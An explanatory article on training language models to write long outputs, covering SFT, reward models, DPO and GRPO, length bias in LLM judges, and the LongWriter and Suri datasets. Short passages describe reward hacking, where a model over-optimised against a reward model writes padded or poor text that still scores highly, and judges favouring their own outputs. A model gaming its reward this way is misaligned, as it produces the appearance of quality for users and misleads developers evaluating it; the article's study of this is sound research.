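# Training language models to produce long coherent outputs and the length-quality trade-off

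## Long outputs and how models are trained to write them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people know these models as chatbots that answer in a few paragraphs, but some tasks, such as writing a research report, a legal document or a chapter of a novel, need much longer text. Producing thousands of words in one response is called long-form generation. For some years it drew little research. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output*, counted 104 papers on long texts at six leading conferences in 2024, and only two were about writing long texts rather than reading them.

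A model that can write long text may still repeat itself, contradict something it wrote ten pages earlier, or add filler. Researchers describe a length-quality trade-off, but the term covers several different problems.

### Writing one token at a time

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Wu and colleagues define long output as starting at 4,000 tokens, which they equate with about 2,600 words. At that rate, a token is roughly two thirds of a word.

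Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens. The model, with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives the response the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the chosen token joins the text on which the next prediction depends. Nothing in this procedure goes back to revise. An error on the first page becomes part of the input for every later page.

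A language model's vocabulary includes an end-of-text token. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model keeps generating until it produces that token or runs out of its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Operators often add a lower cap. Within these limits, the length of a response depends on the probability of the end-of-text token at each step. If that probability were always one in a thousand, responses would average a thousand tokens. In practice it varies with the text and rises sharply after anything that resembles a closing sentence.

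Models pick up this habit of stopping from their training texts, and one experiment suggests that it may not generalize well to longer sequences. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared networks trained to predict the end-of-text token with identical networks that were not, and forced both to continue to the correct length. The networks trained to stop did worse on sequences longer than their training examples. Their internal states tracked position in a way that broke down beyond those lengths. These networks predate today's chatbots, so the result is only a hint about the mechanism.

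A model that can read long inputs cannot necessarily write long outputs. Answering a question about a 100,000-token document may need only a dozen tokens. To write 100,000 tokens, a model must make 100,000 predictions in a row, mostly from its own earlier output, without ending the text early. For a long time, training data favoured long inputs over long outputs. Wu and colleagues found that examples in LongAlign-10k, a dataset for teaching models to use long documents, averaged 12,134 words of input and 169 words of output. LongWriter, the first case below, traced an earlier output limit of about 2,000 words to the short outputs in such examples.

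Product limits have since risen sharply, but models still accept far more text than they can write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* accepts up to 922,000 tokens and writes at most 128,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released in September 2026, has a context window of a million tokens and the same output limit. At two thirds of a word per token, 128,000 tokens is about 85,000 words, the length of a full novel. The limit is only the point where the software cuts off a response, and doesn't measure the quality of a response that long.

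### The training stages and their formulas

Training begins with pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The pretrained model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that a pretrained model asked for the capital of France might continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training on example responses to instructions. It uses the same loss as pretraining (a loss is a number that training tries to make small), but counts only the tokens of the response:

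$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The end-of-text token is among the $T$ tokens, so a 200-word example also trains the model to stop after 200 words. The loss has no term for the response as a whole, so if a character's eyes change colour between chapters, the inconsistency affects the loss only at the few tokens that name the colour.

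Preference training works on whole responses. Its raw material is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, one of which a rater marked as better. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

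The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. A reward model is a network trained to assign these scores by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over many pairs, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one.

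The formula doesn't account for why a response won. If raters tend to pick longer responses, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring length itself, which is called length bias. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, plausibly suggest that raters favour longer responses because complex answers are hard to check and length looks like thoroughness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length bias in an older reward model and the opposite bias in several newer ones, which penalised long answers.

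With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model to raise its score, but hold it close to where it started:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In this objective, $\mathcal{D}$ supplies prompts and the model writes the responses. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually taken after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the trained model's own responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only accurate on text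 similar to its training data. If the language model is optimized too hard against the reward model, it learns to produce poorly written responses that still get high scores, which is called reward hacking. The form most relevant to long writing is length inflation, where responses grow during training without a matching gain in quality.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from a known fact about the objective above: its best possible solution $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log (\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two responses to one prompt, so that awkward term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference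 optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Now $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of preference pairs, and $i$ stands for $w$ or $l$. The fraction compares a response's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the reference, so $s_i$ is positive when training has made that response more likely. Training raises the winner's score, $s_w$, and lowers the loser's, $s_l$, with the largest updates coming from pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The model doesn't need to generate any responses during training.

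In reinforcement learning it does write. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with limits on the size of each step.

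Take four essays with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the deviations from it are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Their squares average 5, whose square root is 2.24. Dividing gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which shrinks the outer values to ±1.16; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

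Every token in a response receives the same advantage. If the best of the four essays contains a page of repetition, the tokens on that page also receive an advantage of 1.34. The standard GRPO objective also averages over the tokens of each response, so each token in a bad 4,000-token essay receives a quarter of the penalty it would in an equally bad 1,000-token essay. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, divides by a fixed constant instead, to remove this incentive to make bad responses longer. *DeepSeekMath* capped its responses at 1,024 tokens, so the original experiments were unlikely to reveal problems with long prose.

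The proportions of these stages have changed over time. According to Lambert, the standard recipe of 2022 used about 10,000 SFT examples, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning against it. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used around a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, then a small round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of the computation, and several 2026 recipes train separate specialists and merge their skills into one model. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers suits mathematics and code, but a program can check little about an essay beyond its word count.

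### Three questions inside one trade-off

Suppose a user asks for forty words on why bread rises and receives this:

> Bread rises because yeast makes gas. The gas comes from the yeast, and it makes the bread rise. Without yeast there would be no gas, and without gas the bread would not rise. Yeast, then, is why the bread rises.

The response meets its forty-word target exactly, and its sentences are grammatical, true and consistent with each other. But the first sentence, which is six words long, contains almost all of the information, so the other 34 words add little except length.

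A word counter can check whether a response reaches the requested length, and often it doesn't, even for short texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four open models from 2025 for news summaries of a set length. The share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 60% for the best model to 7% for the worst. A simple loop fixed nearly all of the drafts by counting the words and sending each draft back with the numbers, so the models could write to length when they didn't have to count the words themselves.

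Keeping each passage good as the text grows depends largely on coherence, meaning how well the parts of a text fit together. Local coherence holds between neighbouring sentences, so that pronouns have clear referents and each step follows from the last. Global coherence holds across the whole text, so that the argument reaches its intended conclusion and a character who dies in chapter three does not speak in chapter nine. *GEIS* (2026), a paper on generating articles, calls for both "a coherent global plan" and "stable local transitions". A model that predicts from recent text can stay locally coherent for a very long time while losing global coherence, and a reader who samples single pages will miss the problem.

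*Does the extra length add anything for the reader?* The bread text fails this test. This is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on what the reader wanted and already knew. A beginner may need a second example that an expert would find unnecessary.

The common evaluation methods differ in how well they cover these questions. Wu and colleagues point out that a text's length indicates little or nothing about its quality. Scoring a text segment by segment gives detailed results when the task has a fixed structure, such as a plan with an entry for each week, but works poorly for stories. The remaining method is to have a reader, usually another language model for texts of this length, assess the whole text or work through a checklist.

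### LLM judges and their taste for length

An LLM judge is a language model that scores a response, or picks the better of two, in place of a human reader. Older automatic measures counted the words a text shared with a reference answer, which makes little sense for an article that could follow many good outlines. Judges don't need a reference and cost far less than human readers. Developers use them to compare finished models, label preference pairs and supply rewards.

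A widely used early judge prompt, from the benchmark MT-Bench, told the judge to ignore length, but longer outputs still tend to win. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although the winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. After the counting loop cut the gap to about one word, the longer summary won 57%. These figures overstate the bias if the longer summaries were better, which the experiment could not determine because it had no human verdicts.

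*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) came closer to separating padding from substance. It tested five judge models on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that a fair judge should call a tie. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. In 25 further pairs, the shorter answer was truncated, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The judges could therefore recognise missing content, but three of them still favoured padded answers. The samples are small (−0.12 is a margin of six verdicts in fifty) and newer models have replaced all five, so the finding that judges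 differ is more reliable than any single score.

Four of Soumik's five judges favoured headings and lists over plain prose more strongly than they favoured longer answers. Preference training tends to add structure and length together, as Lambert's examples show, so correcting for word count alone may not remove all of the bias. The order in which judges see answers can also affect their verdicts. When Zarei and colleagues forced a choice between summaries of equal length, swapping the order reversed up to 53% of one judge's verdicts. Letting judges declare a tie and reason through separate criteria cut the disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65%.

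None of these tests used texts of several thousand words, where a judge must also notice contradictions between distant pages. Length bias raises the score of whichever model writes more in an evaluation, but it can do more harm in training. If the four essays in the earlier example were equally good, but the judge added one point for every extra thousand words, giving scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, the GRPO advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as before. A bonus of a hundredth of a point per thousand words would also produce these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. When the essays in a group are about equally good, even a slight bias toward length can therefore determine what the model learns.

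## LongWriter: training examples set the limit on length

In the summer of 2024, the best chatbots could read a hundred thousand tokens but wrote a few pages at most. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, traced this gap to a shortage of long examples in SFT data and created new ones. Current models write far more than theirs did, but much later work on long writing starts from their dataset, their test or their explanation. The conference version (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added human ratings and further comparisons.

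### Eight models that stopped near 2,000 words

LongWriter first measured how much existing models would write. It used eight prompts, four in English and four in Chinese, asking for a novel, a travel guide to China, a paper on climate change and a history of the Roman Empire. Each prompt specified a length, which varied from 1,000 to 30,000 words. All 48 combinations were run on four commercial models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three from OpenAI) and four open ones. No model wrote much more than 2,000 words. Requests for more than 10,000 words produced shorter responses on average, because the models refused more often. Yet over 1% of user prompts in WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations, explicitly asked for more than 2,000 words.

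The models ended their responses on their own, before reaching their output caps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could return at most 4,096 tokens, or about 2,700 English words, but Bai and colleagues checked that no response had run into its cap. GPT-4o mini stopped just as early, although it had room for 16,384 tokens.

The LongWriter team suspected that the SFT examples limited output length and tested this on GLM-4-9B, an open pretrained model with nine billion parameters. They started from 180,000 chat examples and set several limits on response length. For each limit, they removed the examples with longer responses and trained a separate model on the rest. They then asked each model for texts of up to 4,000 words.

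| Longest response allowed in training | Share of the examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two rows are the most informative because their training sets differ by only 1.9% of the examples, around 3,400 responses, yet the longest output doubled. The first two rows are harder to interpret because the second training set is also more than a third larger than the first. The longest training example isn't a strict limit, since the first model exceeded its own by about 100 words. These results all come from one base model and one collection of examples.

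Still, the result is expected from SFT, which also trains a model to stop where its examples stop. If every training response ends before word 1,000, SFT never trains the model to continue a response past that point, even though the pretraining data included much longer documents. The same mechanism would explain why so many models shared one limit. Developers often train new models on responses from existing ones, so a shortage of long responses passes from one generation to the next.

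LongWriter tested whether preventing a model from stopping early would be enough to produce longer responses. In the test, the probability of the end-of-text token was set to zero until GLM-4-9B-chat, the public chat version of the model, reached the requested length. After the point where it would normally have stopped, the model repeated its answer again and again, or produced strings of repeated words and emojis. This suggests that length depends on decisions made long before the end. A model that has covered the whole Roman Empire in 1,000 words has little left to say, and to fill 10,000 words it would have had to go into more detail from the first page.

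### How AgentWrite builds a long text

Bai and colleagues therefore needed examples that no available model would write in one response. They built AgentWrite, a pipeline in which a model first splits the task into an outline of parts and then writes the parts one after another.

In the first step, the model turns the user's request into a list of parts, each with its main point and a word count. The prompt calls these parts paragraphs, but they are closer to short sections, since each must have 200 to 1,000 words and may have its own subtitle. The team found that shorter parts made the text too fragmented, and that GPT-4o often fell short of the word count when asked for more than 1,000 words in one part.

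Their illustration is a request for a 30,000-word history of the Roman Empire. The plan begins and ends roughly like this:

- Part 1: the origins of the Roman Empire, 700 words
- Part 2: the founding of the Empire, 800 words
- (twelve further parts)
- Part 15: a summary of the Empire's history, 500 words

In the second step, the software calls the model once for each part. When it is time for part 2, the model receives the original request, the full plan, the finished text of part 1 and an instruction to write only part 2. For part 3 it receives parts 1 and 2, and so on. At the end, the software joins the fifteen parts into one document. (With a maximum of 1,000 words per part, this plan can't yield more than 15,000 words, half of what the user wanted.)

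Keeping all the earlier text in view means the model must process far more text than it writes. If each of fifteen parts has 800 words, the model writes 12,000 words, but the software also feeds the earlier parts back to it fourteen times, for a total of 84,000 words. Writing all the parts in parallel from the plan would avoid this extra processing and save time, but then no part could take account of what the others contain.

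### The length score and the quality score

To compare these options, the team built LongBench-Write, a set of 120 writing requests based on real user logs, half in Chinese and half in English. Every request states a word count. There are 26 requests for under 500 words, 36 for 500 to 2,000, 31 for 2,000 to 4,000 and 27 for more than 4,000.

Each response gets two scores. The first measures only length. If $l$ is the requested number of words and $l'$ the actual number, the length score is

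$$S_l = \begin{cases} 100 \cdot \max\big(0,\; 1 - (l'/l - 1)/3\big) & \text{if } l' > l \\[4pt] 100 \cdot \max\big(0,\; 1 - (l/l' - 1)/2\big) & \text{if } l' \le l \end{cases}$$

Take a request for 10,000 words:

| Words written | Calculation | Length score |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 − (2 − 1)/3 | 66.7 |
| 5,000 | 1 − (2 − 1)/2 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 1 − (5 − 1)/2 = −1, raised to 0 | 0 |

A response that is twice the requested length loses fewer points than one that is half of it, because the team considered short responses the more serious failure. The score is zero for responses a third of the requested length or less, and for those four times that length or more. On a 10,000-word request, for example, responses of 500 and 3,000 words both score zero.

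The second score measures quality. GPT-4o rates each response from 1 to 5 on relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience, with instructions to disregard length. The score is the average of these ratings, rescaled to a maximum of 100.

LongWriter also averages the length and quality scores into one overall score, which is less useful because it hides large differences between the two. On the longest requests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0 for length and 78.7 for quality, for an overall score of about 39.

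With AgentWrite, GPT-4o's longest outputs grew from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. The benchmark shows what this did to the text:

| | Length score, 2,000–4,000 words | Length score, over 4,000 | Quality, 2,000–4,000 words | Quality, over 4,000 | Coherence, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 65.5 | 5.6 | 93.0 | 85.3 | 95.2 |
| AgentWrite, parts in sequence | 77.3 | 86.8 | 90.2 | 87.5 | 93.3 |
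| AgentWrite, parts in parallel | 79.2 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 88.5 |

Parallel writing matched the requested lengths slightly better but scored lower on everything else. The coherence column understates the loss in coherence on long texts, because the team used AgentWrite only for the 58 requests of 2,000 words or more, and the other 62 responses were the same in all three rows. If the whole difference comes from those 58 texts, sequential writing lowered their coherence by about 4 points and parallel writing by about 14. Letting the model see the earlier parts, as sequential writing does, therefore prevented most of the loss.

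### LongWriter-6k and the weight of each token

AgentWrite needs a separate call for every part of a text. The team wanted a model that could write the whole text in one response, so it needed training examples.

LongWriter collected 6,000 user requests that called for more than 2,000 words. Half came from GLM-4's own SFT data, mostly in Chinese, and half from WildChat, mostly in English. GPT-4o selected the requests, and a manual check confirmed that over 95% required several thousand words. GPT-4o then wrote the responses through AgentWrite. The team discarded about 0.2% of them, which were too short or had failed, and removed leftover labels such as "paragraph 1". The resulting dataset, LongWriter-6k, has responses of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Most have between 2,000 and 10,000, and fewer than a hundred reach 20,000.

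The final training examples contain only the request and the joined text, not the plan, so the model learns to write in one go what GPT-4o wrote in many steps. The team mixed the 6,000 examples with the 180,000 ordinary ones and trained two base models on the mix. GLM-4-9B became LongWriter-9B, and Llama-3.1-8B became LongWriter-8B.

One detail of the training matters a great deal for long responses. A batch contains responses of very different lengths, and there are two natural ways to average their loss. Suppose there are $M$ responses, and response $i$ has $N_i$ tokens with a total loss of $L_i$:

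$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sequence}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{L_i}{N_i}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} L_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} N_i}$$

The first formula averages within each response and then across responses, so every response counts equally, whereas the second pools all the tokens and gives each one the same weight.

Consider a batch with one response of 100 tokens and one of 10,000:

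| | Weight of a token in the short response | Weight of a token in the long response | Share of the long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged by sequence | 1/200 | 1/20,000 | 50% |
| Averaged by token | 1/10,100 | 1/10,100 | 99% |

Averaging by sequence gives a token in the short response a hundred times the weight of a token in the long one. This includes the end-of-text token, which trains the model to stop. Every earlier token in the long response trains the model to continue, because raising the probability of the actual next word lowers the probability of ending there, but averaging by sequence gives each of these tokens very little weight. The GRPO objective has a related problem because it also divides by the length of each response.

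This choice reversed the approach some of the same researchers had taken a few months earlier. *LongAlign* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2024) gave every response equal weight and reported a gain of about 10% on tasks with long inputs. Those tasks mostly needed short answers, so a few long answers could easily have dominated the training. The LongWriter team found that the same method led to worse results for long outputs, but gave no figures for the difference.

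### What the long examples changed

The first table below shows the length score for each range of requested lengths. The last three rows are ablations, which are versions of LongWriter-9B with one part of the training data removed or changed.

| Length score | Under 500 words | 500–2,000 | 2,000–4,000 | Over 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 91.4 | 65.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.0 | 93.6 | 81.3 | 26.0 |
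| GLM-4-9B-chat | 72.8 | 86.6 | 37.9 | 0.2 |
| LongWriter-8B | 80.2 | 74.5 | 78.1 | 77.9 |
| LongWriter-9B | 83.9 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 80.3 |
| No long examples | 83.8 | 77.8 | 25.7 | 0 |
| Plan included in the output | 85.9 | 79.4 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| Back-translated instructions | 80.1 | 77.9 | 18.1 | 0 |

The judge gave the same responses these quality scores:

| Quality score | Under 500 words | 500–2,000 | 2,000–4,000 | Over 4,000 |
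|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 85.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.5 | 90.4 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat | 89.9 | 88.5 | 84.8 | 78.7 |
| LongWriter-8B | 82.2 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 79.9 |
| LongWriter-9B | 86.2 | 84.8 | 80.2 | 77.3 |
| No long examples | 85.1 | 79.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Plan included in the output | 84.0 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 75.0 |
| Back-translated instructions | 81.4 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 69.9 |

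On requests for more than 4,000 words (8,000 on average), GPT-4o wrote 1,549 words and LongWriter-9B wrote 7,528. In the original test with eight prompts, the LongWriter models reached between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Training examples become scarce at roughly that length, as expected if they set the limit on output length.

Comparing LongWriter-9B with GLM-4-9B-chat is not quite fair, because the chat model also went through preference training. A better baseline is the version of LongWriter-9B trained the same way but without the 6,000 long examples. Without them, the length score for the longest requests falls from 80.3 to 0. Quality across all requests falls from 82.3 to 77.1, mostly because the judge found less breadth and depth. Scores for short requests barely change, so the long examples did not make the model long-winded when users wanted a paragraph. But LongWriter-9B's quality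 score still drops steadily with length, from 86.2 on the shortest requests to 77.3 on the longest.

In the second ablation, the team put AgentWrite's plan at the start of each long training response, so that the model would learn to write an outline first. They removed the outline before scoring. The overall length score rose from 78.6 to 80.9 and the overall quality score fell from 82.3 to 81.8, changes too small to show that writing an outline first helps. The team suggested that the model had already learned from the finished texts to plan without writing an outline.

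The third ablation complicates the claim that training examples set the limit on length. The team took 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining data and had GLM-4-Long write an instruction to fit each one, a method called back-translation. These examples were about as long as those in LongWriter-6k, yet the model trained on them scored 0 for length on the longest requests, no better than the model trained without long examples.

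Long examples may therefore be necessary but not sufficient. Bai and colleagues blamed the messy formatting of web texts and the difference between invented instructions and what real users ask for. Their experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate the two causes. They also overstated how much this method hurt quality. Their overall quality score of 70.0 looks like a misprint, since the scores for the four length ranges average about 76 and their combined score implies about the same figure. A score of 76 is only a point below that of the model trained without long examples.

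Using AgentWrite without the training gave worse results for length. On the longest requests, GLM-4-9B-chat scored 55.8 with the pipeline, while LongWriter-9B scored 80.3 writing in one go. The trained model also takes less compute to run, because it doesn't have to reread its text for every part. But it had the advantage of learning from GPT-4o, a stronger writer than the small model that had to plan and write for itself.

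### GPT-4o as both writer and judge

GPT-4o wrote the long training examples and then graded the models trained on them. If it gives higher scores to its own phrasing and structure, it may also give higher scores to a model that imitates them.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained small "student" models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between the students. Bias is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it.

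For GPT-4o and Gemini, the mean excess was 23.6% with one student model and 27.9% with another, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. The bias was also large for Gemini and Llama, so Gemini may account for much of the effect, or GPT-4o and Llama may favor similar outputs. The study also used ordinary chat prompts rather than requests for long articles. It shows that the risk is real, but one can't subtract its percentages from LongWriter's scores.

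Any bias the judge has toward its own writing can't affect the length scores, which need only a word count. The five-point gain in quality from adding LongWriter-6k is the result most vulnerable to such bias, because only one of the two models compared had trained on texts the judge wrote.

To check GPT-4o as a judge, Bai and colleagues asked four people to score 480 responses. The rank correlation between the human scores and GPT-4o's was 0.51, compared with 0.55 between the human raters. GPT-4o agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but neither agreement was strong. GPT-4o could also have given related models a small fixed bonus that this correlation wouldn't reveal.

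Other human checks suggest a different problem, which is that the judge gave high scores to responses the researchers considered failures. The researchers sorted GPT-4o's responses to the 58 long requests by quality, ignoring length. Without AgentWrite, 20 responses were poor, often because GPT-4o had supplied an outline instead of the article. With AgentWrite, only 5 were poor, while the number of good responses rose from 18 to 27 and the number of high-quality ones from 20 to 26. Yet the judge's scores for the same requests average 89.4 without AgentWrite and 88.9 with it.

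A judge biased towards LongWriter would not explain that, and in one comparison the judge favoured LongWriter less than people did. After a further round of DPO, LongWriter-9B tied with GPT-4o in human annotators' rankings, although the judge put GPT-4o six points ahead. Perhaps the annotators gave credit for meeting the requested length, which the judge was instructed to ignore, or perhaps GPT-4o, as the judge, favoured its own writing. Either way, small differences in the quality scores can't establish which model is better.

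### Restated passages

Changing the judge would not fix a weakness in the texts themselves. Bai and colleagues noticed that AgentWrite's output sometimes restated earlier passages and seemed mechanical, with almost every part ending in a summary or a look ahead. The pipeline's design probably encourages this. GPT-4o writes each part as a separate response, and a chatbot tends to give each response a conclusion, so a document made from fifteen responses can have fifteen endings. The pipeline also has no step in which the model rereads the whole document and cuts repetition.

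SFT then trains the new model to reproduce these habits token by token. LongWriter compares GLM-4-9B-chat with the DPO-trained version of LongWriter-9B as the fairest match, because the two had the same training apart from the extra long-writing data. Breadth and depth rose from 65.4 to 72.7, but coherence fell from 90.6 to 87.5 and clarity from 86.3 to 83.1. The main faults it reports are awkward transitions and repeated patterns. Academic writing improved from 83.0 to 88.1, while literary and creative writing dropped from 82.6 to 76.1. Readers can tolerate a summary after each section better in a report than in a story.

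Bai and colleagues offered one piece of evidence that the long outputs are coherent. They had two other models predict, token by token, about a hundred LongWriter texts of more than 8,192 tokens. The average loss fell towards the end, so the earlier pages must have helped to predict the later ones. They read this as a sign of long-range connections, but a passage that repeats an earlier one is also easier to predict. The test rules out a string of unrelated segments, but it does little to distinguish a connected argument from repetition.

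### What the study started

In the first follow-up, *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that 70.9% of the requests in LongWriter-6k had no stated length. Some of the others had responses far from the stated length, such as 16,199 words for a request for 50,000. The team removed the requests without a length, then dropped every response with a length score below 80, which left only 666 examples.

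They trained GLM-4-9B-chat on these 666 examples and about 13,000 ordinary ones. It reached an overall score of 79.9, against 80.5 for LongWriter-9B, with less than 4% as many training instances. It needed fewer partly because it was already a finished chat model, and filtering by the benchmark's own length score naturally helps on that benchmark. But their tests on Qwen2-7B-Instruct suggest that the discarded examples did some harm. Training that model on all 6,000, with as many ordinary examples, raised its length score only from 48.9 to 52.8 and cut its quality score from 85.9 to 80.0. Training it on the 666 alone raised the length score to 70.4 and lowered quality by only three points.

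Other developers reused the data and the test. *Long-VITA* (2025), a model for long videos and documents, was trained partly on LongWriter-6k. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) still used LongBench-Write to study how to pick each token, and recorded scores of 78 to 81 at ordinary settings.

The LongWriter models were less reliable than you would expect from their average scores. On requests for 8,192 words, *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that they scored 22 and 32 points higher on length than their base models, but adhered poorly to length overall. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of LongWriter-8B's output could vary enormously across repeats of the same request.

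Later researchers also moved away from both halves of the method. In *Beyond Outlining*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticised AgentWrite as a "static workflow focused solely on length extension" and built a system that revises its plan while it writes. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), two of whom were among the original researchers, called synthetic long examples "overly artificial and structurally monotonous" and replaced them entirely with reinforcement learning.

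## Suri and Self-Lengthen: other sources of long training examples

LongWriter got its long examples from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the ones it trained. This approach costs money, may conflict with the provider's terms of use, and isn't available to anyone who already has the strongest model. Two other projects from 2024 got long examples from different sources. Suri started with long texts by human writers and had a model write instructions to match them. Self-Lengthen had a model expand its own short answers, then trained it on the results.

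### Human texts with instructions added afterwards

For *Suri*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) collected 20,000 English texts, in roughly equal parts from published books, fan fiction and web pages such as blog posts and obituaries. They cut the texts to between 2,048 and 5,024 words, then used GPT-4 Turbo to generate a back-translated instruction from each one.

Each instruction in Suri has a main goal and about ten constraints, which is more detail than most real users include in a request. Some constraints concern content, such as a supportive mother and an absent father, and others concern style, such as short, choppy sentences for emphasis. A little over half apply to large parts of the text, and the rest apply to a single place. The constraints follow the order of the original text, so they work as a loose outline, and a model that stops early or loses track of the outline will miss the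 later ones.

Three annotators checked 30 of the instructions against their texts. The texts fully met about 87% of the constraints and partly met the rest.

### Corrupted instructions in place of bad texts

For long writing, a preference pair usually requires a second text of several thousand words and a reader to compare the two on faithfulness, coherence and detail. Pham and colleagues avoided both by keeping the text fixed and changing the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo slightly edited every constraint in it so that the text no longer satisfied that constraint. For example, a request for a first-person narrator became one for a third-person narrator.

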